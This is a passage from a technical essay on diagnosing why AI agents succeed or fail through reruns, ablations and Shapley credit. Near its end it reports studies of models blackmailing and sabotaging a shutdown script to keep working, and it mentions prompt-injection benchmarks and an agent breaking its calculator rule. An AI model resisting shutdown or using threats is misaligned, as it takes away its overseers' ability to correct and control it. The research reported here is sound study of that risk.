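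The comparison is flawed, though, because the false statement appears once in the baseline, in the model's reasoning, and twice in the other versions. Some of the increase may therefore come from repeating the claim or setting it apart. In a separate test on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, setting the claim apart without naming a source accounted for some of the increase. The comparison among the outside sources is more reliable, because each includes the extra copy. Llama 3.3 70B rejected false arithmetic in 60 per cent of cases when the copy came from the user, 87 per cent when it came from memory and only 3 per cent when it came from the calculator. A company that moved a fact from its agent's instructions to a tool result could therefore change the agent's behaviour even if the wording stayed the same.

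But it might not change the results of the work. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, and the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. An engineer who measured only whether the invoice agent objected to a wrong balance would overestimate how much the source of the balance mattered to the payments.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested neutral replacement text in conversations where a user reveals a task piece by piece. The researchers replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as recorded, and had the same model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Because this edit also shortens the conversation, which might itself help the model, the researchers repeated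 the word in 264 conversations until each reply had as many words as the original. In those conversations, the gain was 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short one, so it came from removing the model's earlier replies, and length had almost no effect. The researchers acknowledge that a long string of one repeated word is itself peculiar text.

The averages combine changes in both directions. On tasks with a pass-or-fail score, the neutral replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The lost successes are more relevant to routine work because they suggest that about one success in seven depended on something the model had written earlier, though some would probably have been lost anyway. Li and colleagues compared each edited conversation with the original rather than with a fresh rerun, which would have shown how often the result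 changes without any edit. When they ran 60 of their strongest single-reply edits three times each with the same settings, the effect of 17 edits varied between helpful, harmful and neutral.

Their method also keeps the user's messages fixed, although a real user might have answered a bare "Acknowledged" differently. The same problem would arise whenever the invoice agent asks a clerk a question, because the clerk's recorded answer may not fit the edited agent's question.

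### Redrawing one step redraws the later ones

When an engineer reruns an early step, the agent also makes all its later decisions again, so the effect of that one step is hard to isolate. Suppose a supplier resends a bill under a new number, so the payment tool will not catch the duplicate. At step 1 the agent opens the bill. At step 2 it queries the ledger nine times out of ten. At step 3 it holds the bill if the ledger showed an earlier payment, and pays if it skipped the query. In one logged run the agent skipped the query and paid the duplicate.

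If the engineer redraws step 3, the agent pays again every time, because its context still contains no ledger result. Redrawing step 2 prevents the mistake nine times out of ten. Redrawing step 1 prevents it just as often, because the agent then reaches step 2 again and usually makes the query, even though opening the invoice had nothing to do with the mistake. The first two steps therefore look equally responsible if the engineer considers only the size of the effect.

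Shah deals with this by looking for what he calls the point of commitment. For each step, the software estimates how far redrawing it shifts the outcome, with a confidence interval. The step responsible is the latest one whose interval excludes zero, the last point at which deciding again could have saved the run. In the example this is step 2.

The step that the rule identifies depends on the number of reruns as well as on the agent. A late step with a small but real effect will have an interval that includes zero after 20 reruns and perhaps not after 500, so the identified step can move later as the engineer does more reruns. The rule also identifies only one step, though sometimes two have to go wrong together. For those cases, Shah divides the responsibility between the steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The measured effect also always includes random variation in the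 later steps. Removing it would require both versions of the run to use the same random draws, which Shah describes as hard once their contexts have diverged.

The same procedure works on a successful run, but the change in success rate is smaller. If the agent queried the ledger and held the duplicate bill in the logged run, redrawing step 2 lowers the success rate from 100 to 90 per cent, a shift of 10 points compared with 90 for the failed run. About a third of the time, an engineer who reran step 2 ten times would see no failures and would probably conclude that the step hadn't mattered.

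Shah tested the method on two synthetic models with known causes. In the first, the middle of three steps was decisive, and the point-of-commitment rule identified it correctly. In the second, two steps had to fail together, and the Shapley estimate correctly divided the blame almost equally between them. Such tests are necessary because nobody knows the true answer for a real agent. But Shah set the models' probabilities, so the tests show only that the calculations are right, not whether software can restore a real agent's earlier state accurately enough for the answer to mean anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah does not report how often a rerun reproduces the logged action, and they found no such measurement in the other methods they reviewed.

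### Judges that only read the log

Giving the finished log to a language model and asking which step was responsible takes much less computation. Early tests of this method on failures gave poor results. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, consists of failed runs by teams of agents, each annotated with the agent and the step at fault. Shah cites a best score of about 14 per cent for naming the step. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right agent in 52 per cent of the runs by hand-built systems but the right step in only 10 per cent. *DoVer* (2025) numbered the steps in the log and improved the prompt, and GPT-5 still found the right step only about 20 per cent of the time.

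Identifying the decisive step in a failure is difficult partly because there may not be one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested this on 596 failed runs, mostly without relying on anyone's judgment. After each step, the software checked whether the correct remaining actions could still bring the database to its intended state. In 66 runs, there was a step after which they no longer could. The check found no such step in the other 530, presumably because many of these agents stopped early or left something undone that they could still have done. A judge that has to name one decisive step in such a run has no well-defined answer.

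Later benchmarks get their labels from edited reruns. The 2026 benchmark *Who&When Pro* starts from successful runs, replays each one exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error, and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data to train its own method, the benchmark keeps a case only if the error turned the success into a failure. This gave 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, each run with a known faulty step. This selection makes sense for studying failure, but the discarded cases would be more useful for studying success because they contain the mistakes that the agents recovered from.

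Judges seem to do much better on these runs. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three judges on 311 runs of an agent that plays a text game, each 30 steps long. GPT-4.1 found the injected error in 58.8 per cent of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and o3 in 56.3 per cent. But a simple classifier that counts words and sees only one step at a time found every error. The same kind of classifier found 95 per cent of the errors in 3,276 runs of another agent. In one run, the agent announced that a book was ready to be placed, though an earlier step showed that the book was not there. A reader has to compare the two steps to see the mistake, which the classifier couldn't do, so it must have picked up traces that the injection left in the wording.

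The injection also showed in the log's layout, since the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored nearly 100 per cent. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost 4 and 9. The untrained judges were therefore probably reading the log and not relying on the missing reasoning, but they still missed more than two errors in five.

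AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao audited, includes 55 natural failures, meaning ones that nobody injected. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge and reading the whole log, found the faulty step in 54.5 per cent of these, while a classifier that read one step at a time found it in 20 per cent. On injected failures the classifier did better, by 65.7 to 48.1 per cent. The natural sample is small and most of it came from one type of task, but it suggests that artificial errors can understate how much a judge gains from reading a whole log.

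Training a judge on the results of reruns may provide better evidence than ordinary reading at a similarly low price. *AgenTracer* used reruns and injected faults to label a large set of failures, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18 per cent. Because Who&When is an existing benchmark that was not generated with *AgenTracer*'s own injections, this model is less likely to have succeeded by detecting traces of injection than the models Xu and Gao trained.

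The explanation that a rerun tests can come from a judge as well as from the agent's own account. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) describes *DoVer*, which divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task and has a model read the log and guess what went wrong in each. *DoVer* then changes the suspect instruction or plan and resumes the run from that point to see whether the change helps.

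*CausalFlow* tests each step of a failed run instead of guessing which one was responsible. A model writes three corrected versions of each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. Bonagiri and colleagues report that this repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, but they re-executed the rest of the run only for the programming tasks, which supplied 201 of the repairs. For the arithmetic, web-search and medical questions, a model predicted how the run would have ended, so the other 354 repairs again rest on a judge's opinion.

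Even the 201 executed repairs are weaker evidence about causes than they appear. In the same programming tests, a method that has the model criticise and rewrite its answer fixed 80 per cent of its own failures. If a second attempt fixes most failures, a success after replacing step 4 is little evidence that step 4 caused the failure. *CausalFlow* would need fresh reruns from the same step, without the correction, to show how much the correction added.

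Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how explaining behaviour from finished logs alone can mislead. They examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs in which some of the material that the agents read contains planted attacks. Responses from online services carried the attack in 84.9 per cent of the runs where it worked. That figure mostly reflects the design of the benchmark rather than a special danger in service responses, because the designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6 per cent of the test cases that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify.

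Someone who studied the invoice agent's successes this way would have the same problem. Finding a ledger query in 97 per cent of the successful runs would not show that the query explains the success if 97 per cent of all runs include one. The agent fails so rarely that there are hardly any failures to compare with, so the engineer would have to create some by removing the query.

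## Finding out why a task succeeded

Finding a change that reliably turns a failed run into a success helps explain the failure, because few changes do that. Successes are harder to explain this way because many changes would make a successful run fail. Deleting the invoice or disconnecting the bank would do so, but neither explains why the agent avoids duplicate payments. Engineers can also often remove something that looks like a good reason for the success and see almost no change, because something else does the same job.

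Researchers have paid little attention to this problem, since most rerun methods start from a run that went wrong. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, gives a general formula for the contribution of an event eᵢ, such as a tool call, to a run τ:

ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ[eᵢ → ∅]).

Here U is the score for the outcome, and the last term is the score after the engineer deletes the event and the agent continues without it. The formula applies equally well to successes, but three of the methods in the survey, including those of Shah and *CausalFlow*, look for the cause of a failure. C3 instead measures how one agent's message affects a team's result by holding the earlier history fixed and sampling alternative messages.

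*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) shows how a study of failures can exclude routine work. The researchers ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. They then reran only failed attempts, from 21 tasks where the results were mixed enough for a failure to be informative. The reruns therefore left out more than half of the tasks because the agent always succeeded at them. The researchers used ten successful runs only as decoys, to see whether a judge model would find mistakes in them.

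### Lucky and reliable successes

Before explaining a success, an engineer should ask whether it would happen again, and the repeated attempts help answer that. Suppose the invoice agent holds back a duplicate bill in one logged run but pays it in seven of ten fresh reruns. The logged success was mostly luck, and the engineer can redraw the steps one at a time to find the choice that happened to go well. If the agent holds the bill in all ten reruns, the engineer has to remove things instead to find out what the success depends on. Even ten successes out of ten don't prove that the agent will always succeed. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time will pass eight attempts in a row 43 per cent of the time, so success on some of the 77 tasks is probably less reliable than it looks.

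In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use "lucky" in a different sense. They scored 1,136 successful runs of a coding agent, which used eight models on 47 tasks. A run scored well if it resembled other successful runs at the same task and the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order. Blind retries and backtracking lowered the score. By this measure, 20.2 per cent of the successes were ideal, 69.1 per cent were solid and 10.7 per cent were "Lucky Passes". The lucky share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent depending on the model.

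The score comes from the log, not from reruns. An agent that struggles every time but always completes the task would score badly on every run, though its success would not be luck. A tidy run could also have depended on one lucky guess. Low scores are a reasonable way to choose which successes to rerun, but only the reruns can show whether luck was involved.

Faulty steps are common even in successful runs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9 per cent of successful runs by agents that research a question over many steps. In the 1,000 runs of *AgentProcessBench* (2026), both successes and failures contained correct and incorrect steps, but failures had a higher proportion of incorrect ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs that earned full marks on τ², a benchmark that checks the final state of a database and the agent's closing message. In 11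 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its own text although its rules required a calculator tool. The benchmark does not penalize this shortcut as long as the result is right.

Some of these faults may not be real. In the study with the decoys, judges from the GPT-6 family reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. The engineer can test whether a fault mattered by restarting the run just after it. If the agent still succeeds nearly every time, something later in the run makes up for the fault.

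### When either safeguard is enough

Suppose the company tests its agent only on duplicate bills. The agent's ledger check catches 95 per cent of them when the agent is instructed to check the ledger, and 40 per cent when it isn't, because the model sometimes checks unprompted. The payment tool independently catches 90 per cent. The company pays a duplicate only if both miss it, so the success rate is 1 − (1 − L)(1 − T), where L and T are the shares that the ledger check and the tool catch.

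| Ledger instruction | Tool's duplicate check | Duplicates that get through | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Deleted | Present | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 94% |
| Present | Switched off | 0.05 | 95% |
| Deleted | Switched off | 0.60 | 40% |

Deleting the instruction loses 5.5 points and switching off the tool's check loses 4.5, but removing both loses 59.5. An engineer who tested each separately might expect to lose only 10 points by removing both, because each safeguard looks dispensable when the other is still working.

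Even a single removal does more harm than it seems to. Without the instruction, the share of duplicates that the company pays rises from 0.5 to 6 per cent, a twelvefold increase, and without the tool's check it rises to 5 per cent. When a system nearly always succeeds, the failure rate is a better guide to the effect of a removal than the success rate.

Adding one safeguard at a time to a system with neither is also misleading. The instruction alone gains 55 points and the tool's check alone gains 54, a total of 109, but the two together gain only 59.5. Shah describes the same pattern for a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Each step looks fully responsible when the other is held at its bad action, but almost irrelevant when the other is redrawn.

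### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which Shah uses for such failures, divides the joint effect fairly by averaging over every order in which the parts could arrive. If the instruction comes first, it raises success from 40 to 95 per cent, and the tool then adds 4.5 points. If the tool comes first, it raises success from 40 to 94 per cent, and the instruction adds 5.5. The shares are therefore

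- instruction: (55 + 5.5) / 2 = 30.25 points
- tool's check: (54 + 4.5) / 2 = 29.25 points

and they add up to exactly 59.5. For n parts, with v(S) as the success rate when only the parts in the set S are present, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that leaves out i. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, each needing many reruns, so Shah's software samples random orders instead and pairs each order with its reverse. It also measures v(S) afresh whenever the same combination comes up again, because reusing the first estimate would make the shares look more certain than they are.

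*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) is a rare study that uses this method to explain what a task's success depends on. It studies robots whose model chooses movements from camera images and other inputs. The researchers divide a task into phases and treat each kind of input in each phase as one block. They restart the robot from the same initial state, replace the inputs in some blocks, let it carry on, and calculate each block's share of the final success. The robot receives fresh observations throughout, because recorded images would no longer match the arm's position once its movements changed. The result is a map of which inputs the success depends on and when.

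Shapley shares poorly predict what will happen if someone removes a part. Suppose another company has two safeguards that catch entirely different duplicates. Success is 40 per cent with neither, 70.25 with the first alone, 69.25 with the second alone and 99.5 with both. The shares are again 30.25 and 29.25, but removing either safeguard now lowers success by its whole share, about 30 points, compared with about 5 for the invoice agent. The two cases differ in their interaction, which is the joint success rate minus the two separate rates plus the rate with neither. It is zero for the other company and 99.5 − 95 − 94 + 40 = −49.5 points for the invoice agent, whose safeguards overlap heavily. An engineer who reports the shares should also report the four success rates.

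The shares also depend on what counts as the absence of a safeguard. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) discusses three baselines for an agent's actions: random behaviour, a fixed reference policy, or whatever the same agent usually does. In the invoice calculation, an agent without the instruction still checks the ledger sometimes, and that habit accounts for the 40 per cent that neither share includes. If the engineer blocked the ledger check instead, the success rate would be zero with neither safeguard and 90 per cent with the tool alone. The shares would become 52.25 points for the ledger check and 47.25 for the tool, an 18-point rise for the tool even though the tool itself had not changed.

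### One run and a class of tasks

In one logged run, the agent queried the ledger, found the earlier payment and held the bill. When asked why it did not pay twice, it answers "I checked the ledger". That is true, but it omits the payment tool's own check for duplicates, which never ran because the agent never called the tool. If the engineer restarts the run just after the ledger result with the tool's check switched off, the agent will almost certainly hold the bill again. The ledger check prevented the second payment in this run, and the tool's check was an unused backup.

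The agent's answer does not fully explain the company's good record, which covers many runs, including those where the agent missed the duplicate. The tool stops nine in ten of the duplicates the agent misses. A manager who thought the answer explained the whole record might drop the tool's check, and the company would then pay one duplicate in 20 instead of one in 200. The agent could have corrected the manager only if its context mentioned what the tool does.

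An average over a class can hide as much as a single run. Suppose the tool catches 90 per cent of duplicates because nine in ten arrive under their old invoice number, which it always rejects, and the rest arrive under a new number, which it never recognises. Deleting the ledger instruction then changes nothing for the bills with old numbers, but success on the renumbered bills falls from 95 to 40 per cent. The average loss is only 5.5 points because the 55-point loss affects one bill in ten. If a supplier began to renumber all its unpaid bills, the instruction that had looked almost redundant would be the main protection.

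The engineer also has to choose a class in which the safeguards can affect the result. If one bill in 200 is a duplicate, an agent with neither safeguard still handles 99.7 per cent of bills correctly, so rerunning a random sample of last month's bills would make both safeguards look useless.

### Removing instruction files

The best published evidence on removing parts of a working agent's setup comes from coding. More than 60,000 public software projects contain a file, usually called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Researchers can delete this file and give the agent the same task again.

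Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested how instruction files affected four agents on 438 tasks. On the 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file, it raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Files written by an AI model lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 on the other, also within the range of chance. Both kinds of file increased costs by about 20 per cent. The files changed how the agents worked much more than whether they succeeded. For example, the agents used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

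Removing one category of instructions at a time from the AI-written files also made no significant difference. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 68.1 per cent of the 138 tasks with the full file, 66.7 per cent without the testing instructions, 63.8 per cent without the tool instructions and 62.3 per cent without the overview of the code. The drop of almost six points without the overview would matter in practice, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance.

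Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the AI-written files mostly repeated the projects' other documentation. To test this, they deleted the documentation and example code and ran three of the agents with and without the file. The file raised success by 2.7 percentage points on average. With the documentation in place, it had raised the same agents' success by about 0.2 points, calculated from the published success rates. So the documentation probably masked some of the file's value, though not much. Each agent attempted each task only once, and 2.7 points across three agents and 138 tasks is about 11 attempts. The agents could also still get information from the code itself, which could not be deleted.

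Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared giving agents no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of topic files they could choose to open. Across 288 runs by two agents, the success rates in that order were 53.3, 55.6 and 55.6 per cent for Claude Code and 58.8, 56.9 and 52.9 per cent for Codex. These results are weak evidence that the files have no effect, because Khatri estimates that the design would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57 per cent of the time.

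Most of Khatri's tasks always succeeded or always failed, so the file could change the result of only a few. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for only one agent, so an explanation of one agent's successes may not hold for another agent on the same tasks. Khatri concludes that no manipulation can show an effect on tasks that always pass or always fail, but for tasks that always pass, this is true only of mild manipulations. An engineer could make any of those tasks fail by removing enough, and how much it takes would be informative.

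Removing part of an agent's setup can also affect things other than whether it succeeds. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small code changes with and without the file. The median running time was 28.6 per cent lower with it, but they did not test whether the code was correct. This result seems to conflict with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, but Lulla and colleagues had picked projects with informative files and changes of at most 100 lines. A company that asks why its agent succeeds should decide whether success includes finishing quickly and cheaply.

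Deleting a file is a poor test of whether an agent relies on it when the agent can get the same information elsewhere, such as from the code. A better test is to make the file contradict the other source. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents follow an out-of-date description in the instruction file even when they recognise that the code contradicts it, and that adding one sentence corrects this. This shows that the agents rely on the file, which the project's developers need to know before they let it go out of date.

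Deleting a rule can have effects beyond what the rule governs. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), language models wrote network programs from a written specification, which the researchers then attacked. Adding a missing rule to a specification changed only the check that the rule described, but deleting one of seven rules from a complete specification made the whole program worse. The researchers leave the reason open. If instructions for agents behave the same way, missing ledger checks might not fully explain a fall in the invoice agent's success after someone deletes the ledger sentence, and the engineer should check the logs for other changes in behaviour.

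### Changing stored experience, tools and inherited work

An engineer can remove one part to see whether the agent needs it, or remove everything else to see whether that part is enough. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, ran the second kind of test on an agent that stores lessons from earlier tasks. The lessons were of four types: facts about the environment ("memory"), rules for particular situations ("strategy"), sequences of steps ("workflow") and methods that carry over between kinds of task ("skill").

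| Lessons available | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 30% |
| Memory only | 86.6% | 36% |
| Strategy only | 91.0% | 32% |
| Workflow only | 97.0% | 34% |
| Skill only | 86.6% | 35% |
| All four | 96.3% | 42% |

In the household tasks, where the agent cleans, heats and moves objects in a simulated home, the gains from each of the four types of lesson used alone add up to 59.6 points, but using all four together gains only 20.9. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the workflow lessons account for most of the improvement. But strategy lessons alone achieve three-quarters of it, so by the same reasoning they account for most of it too. Both can be true because the gains overlap.

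No single type of lesson was enough for the shopping tasks. In one, the agent had to buy yellow pillow covers. With any single type, it found the right product, opened a page of product details that had no working purchase button, and pressed "Buy Now" until it ran out of steps. With all four types, it used a workflow lesson to find the product, learned from a memory lesson that such pages are read-only, followed a strategy lesson to go back, and completed the purchase. The lessons worked only in combination here, so adding them one at a time would have undervalued each. All the figures come from the best of several rounds, with one attempt per task, so they are somewhat inflated.

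*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) varied the code that coding agents started from. It used 100 chains of related bugs, 304 in all, from the histories of 54 projects. The agent fixed each bug either in a copy of the code where the project's developers had correctly fixed the earlier ones, or on top of its own earlier fixes. Averaged over seven models and three set-ups, agents fixed 58.9 per cent of the bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5 per cent when they started from their own. Letting the agent keep its conversation from the earlier bugs raised the second figure only to 36.9 per cent. Success at a later bug therefore depended heavily on what earlier work had left in the code, and this cause could not be identified from a log of the later run.

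Agents failed to fix 663 later bugs when building on their own work, but in 318 of those cases (48 per cent) the same model succeeded from the correct state. Jin and colleagues attribute these 318 failures to the inherited code. The agents would probably have fixed some of these bugs on a second attempt from the flawed code too, so 48 per cent is likely to be an overestimate. The average decline in success is much more secure. The first bug in each chain starts from identical code in both conditions, so it serves as an unplanned rerun, and the two success rates for that bug differed by only one or two percentage points.

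One of the three set-ups also changed the agent's tools, so that it could no longer edit files directly and had to describe each change to a separate, usually smaller model. Starting from correct code, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 64.5 per cent of bugs with the ordinary editor and 63.5 per cent with the helper model, whereas GPT-5.4-mini fell from 61.8 to 36.2 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini's success therefore depended much more on the ordinary editor.

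### Graded edits

Removing one thing shows whether a success survives that change. Graded edits apply a change in increasing amounts to find how large it can get before the agent fails. For the invoice agent, the engineer could prepare the same duplicate in several versions: an exact copy, one with a missing dash in the invoice number, one with a new number, one with a new number and date, and one that also splits the amount across two bills. Rerunning the task several times at each level gives a success rate for each. Two agents that both catch every exact copy may have very different success rates on the more altered versions. The level at which success drops sharply also suggests why the agent succeeded. An agent that holds every version except the one with the split amount is probably matching amounts.

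Jin and colleagues' chains form a series of this kind, since each later bug rests on more of the agent's own code. When GPT-5.5 worked on its own earlier fixes, it fixed 62.5 per cent of first bugs, 40.5 per cent of second bugs and 28.2 per cent of third bugs. When it started from the correct state instead, it fixed 61.2, 70.4 and 75.9 per cent, so the later bugs were not inherently harder. *SWE-Residual* (2026) grades starting points another way, by recording what fraction of the final tests each one already passes. Its 111 tasks begin from another agent's unfinished work, and 69 of them have two or three alternative starting states. An engineer could plot an agent's success against that fraction, although two states that pass the same number of tests may leave very different work to do.

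A dose-response comparison needs conditions that differ only in amount. Khatri describes one result as dose-dependent. In a project whose file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt and 1.67 times when it could open the same text on demand. The last two conditions contain the same warning and differ only in how the agent receives it, so they are not a smaller and a larger dose. The pattern also rests on four tasks, one of which showed the opposite pattern.

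Varying the detail in an instruction may not change the result. *When Talk Isn't Code* took a security rule already in a specification and added a worked example of the attack it should prevent. The attack succeeded in two of 12 runs both before and after the change. Deleting the rule might still have mattered, so the lack of change after adding detail doesn't show that an instruction is unnecessary.

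*Who&When Pro* leaves out the runs in which an agent recovered from an injected error. Researchers could sort those runs, together with the ones that failed, by the size of the error to estimate how large a mistake an agent can usually recover from.

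## Does rerunning show more than asking?

The company could save itself the reruns and ask its invoice agent whether it needs the ledger instruction. One question costs one call to the model, while a proper test of the instruction costs dozens of runs. The case for paying that price rests on four premises:

1. If changing one thing and nothing else changes the result, the result depended on that thing.
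2. The agent in the rerun is the same as the agent that did the original work.
3. The edit changes only what the engineer says it changes.
4. The agent's account is not a direct reading of what caused its behaviour.

If an engineer can hold the agent fixed and change only one thing, a difference in the results is evidence about causes. If the agent's explanation isn't based on observing those causes, it cannot replace that evidence. All four premises are open to objection, and changing only one thing is the hardest to achieve in practice.

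### One change and one difference

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied the first premise on a large scale with a system called CHIVE. For its main tests, CHIVE draws 30 responses from a model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30 per cent of the responses to a prompt. It chooses a yes-or-no question to identify the behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. Each experiment edits the prompt and draws another 30 responses, and a third model answers the question for each response.

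One of these behaviours was a coding mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Gemma was explaining a script in which the function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma treated the first number as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was unchanged, so the original names had caused the mistake.

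The size of a difference is harder to interpret. Replacing only "max" cut the error rate from 87 to 17 per cent, and replacing only "min" cut it to 7 per cent. These reductions add up to 150 points, far more than the original 87. The mistake mostly happened when both names were present, so replacing either one eliminated most of the errors. Removing either of the invoice agent's overlapping safeguards, by contrast, changes little. A difference therefore shows that the result depended on what was changed, but not how much of the result to credit to it.

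Someone also has to decide what counts as a difference. When the investigator asked Gemma to look for bugs, the error rate fell from 87 to 43 per cent. In its report, the investigator still claimed to have refuted the idea that Gemma was ignoring a bug to seem helpful, because the mistake remained common. But halving the error rate hardly refutes that idea. Karvonen and colleagues accept that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong, and they base their evaluations only on the measured rates.

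### The same agent, a new decision

The premise that the agent is the same in the original run and the rerun is easier to defend for AI than for people, since the engineer can restore both the model and its context. The rerun differs only in that the model selects its actions again.

That difference leads to the main objection, that a rerun shows the agent's habits and not the decision it actually made. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an argument for reruns. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can produce many different lines of working from the same prompt, so a single one is a poor guide to what drives the model. The researchers therefore sample many continuations from each point in the text.

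Reruns can show how an agent usually behaves, which is what matters to a manager who wants to shorten next month's prompt. For one particular payment, no number of reruns can give more than the odds that an instruction made the difference. In the invoice example, the agent's ledger check catches 95 per cent of duplicates with the instruction and 40 per cent without it. The instruction therefore makes the difference for at least 55 of every 95 duplicates caught with it, or 58 per cent. The figure is exactly 58 per cent if the instruction never stops the agent from making a check it would otherwise have made.

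Asking an agent why it made a choice has the same problem in a worse form, because the agent answers with hindsight. A rerun puts the model back in the state it was in when it made the choice.

### Making a clean edit

Deleting the ledger instruction removes a command, shortens the prompt and may take away the only mention of the ledger. If the agent then pays more duplicates, any of these changes could be the reason. The engineer can separate them by testing several versions of the prompt.

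| Version of the prompt | What it keeps | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Everything | How much results vary by chance |
| The same order in different words | The order and the mention of the ledger | Whether the exact wording matters |
| "The ledger lists past payments" instead of the order | The mention only | Whether the order matters |
| An equally long order about date formats | Only the length and tone | Whether the mention adds anything |
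| Sentence deleted | Neither, in a shorter prompt | Whether length matters, compared with the row above |

The unedited version is the control for every other row. The date-format instruction is an imperfect neutral edit because it might make the agent pay attention to dates and notice an old invoice. It would be sensible to add a second neutral sentence on another subject.

Each edit needs to be tested in several wordings because models sometimes react to trivial changes. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a story's heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after minor edits to the prompt. To exclude such cases, they describe each edit by its purpose, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and have another agent write its own version. They keep the result only if the effect recurs, which it did for about 90 per cent of the edits. A separate check for edits that changed more than one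 thing removed about another tenth. A strong model had designed these experiments specifically to isolate causes, so an engineer who writes one edit by hand should expect at least as many faults.

An edit can also create a situation the model would never reach by itself. Macar and colleagues measured this problem in two scenarios in which models threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts into the models' written reasoning. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from a different model or from another run of the same model. For comparison, they had the model continue from the same point many times and selected continuations that expressed the thought they wanted.

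The sentences from outside barely changed how often the models made threats. Sentences the model had produced on the spot had much larger effects, and for some kinds of thought they eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences drew no reaction in the surrounding reasoning, compared with 11.4 per cent of the model's own.

For the invoice agent, this means that an engineer who types "no need to look at the ledger" into the agent's reasoning may find that it looks anyway, and wrongly conclude that it will always check the ledger. A better test is to let the agent choose repeatedly at that step and compare the runs in which it skips the ledger with those in which it checks. The context is identical up to that point, so only chance determines which group a run falls into. This test works only if the agent sometimes skips the ledger.

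The model's own sentences may not isolate the intended change either. Macar and colleagues selected them by their similarity to the intended meaning, but a sentence written for the situation may also contain specifics, such as a workable alternative to blackmail. Some of its larger effect could come from those specifics rather than from the intended doubt or concern.

### The shutdown experiments

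The best-known dispute over a clean edit concerns models that resist being switched off. In September 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In the test, the model works at a command line and solves a short series of arithmetic problems. After a few of them, a message warns that requesting the next problem will shut down the machine. The model can request it anyway or tamper with the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o4-mini tampered in 23.4 per cent of runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

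Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that this behavior, which looks like self-preservation, came from conflicting instructions. The model had been told to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, but not which came first. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning.

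| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro runs that complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

In many of the 93 per cent of runs that did not comply in the first version, the model merely saved its results, submitted answers early or read the shutdown script, without sabotaging it. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting, in 500 runs each.

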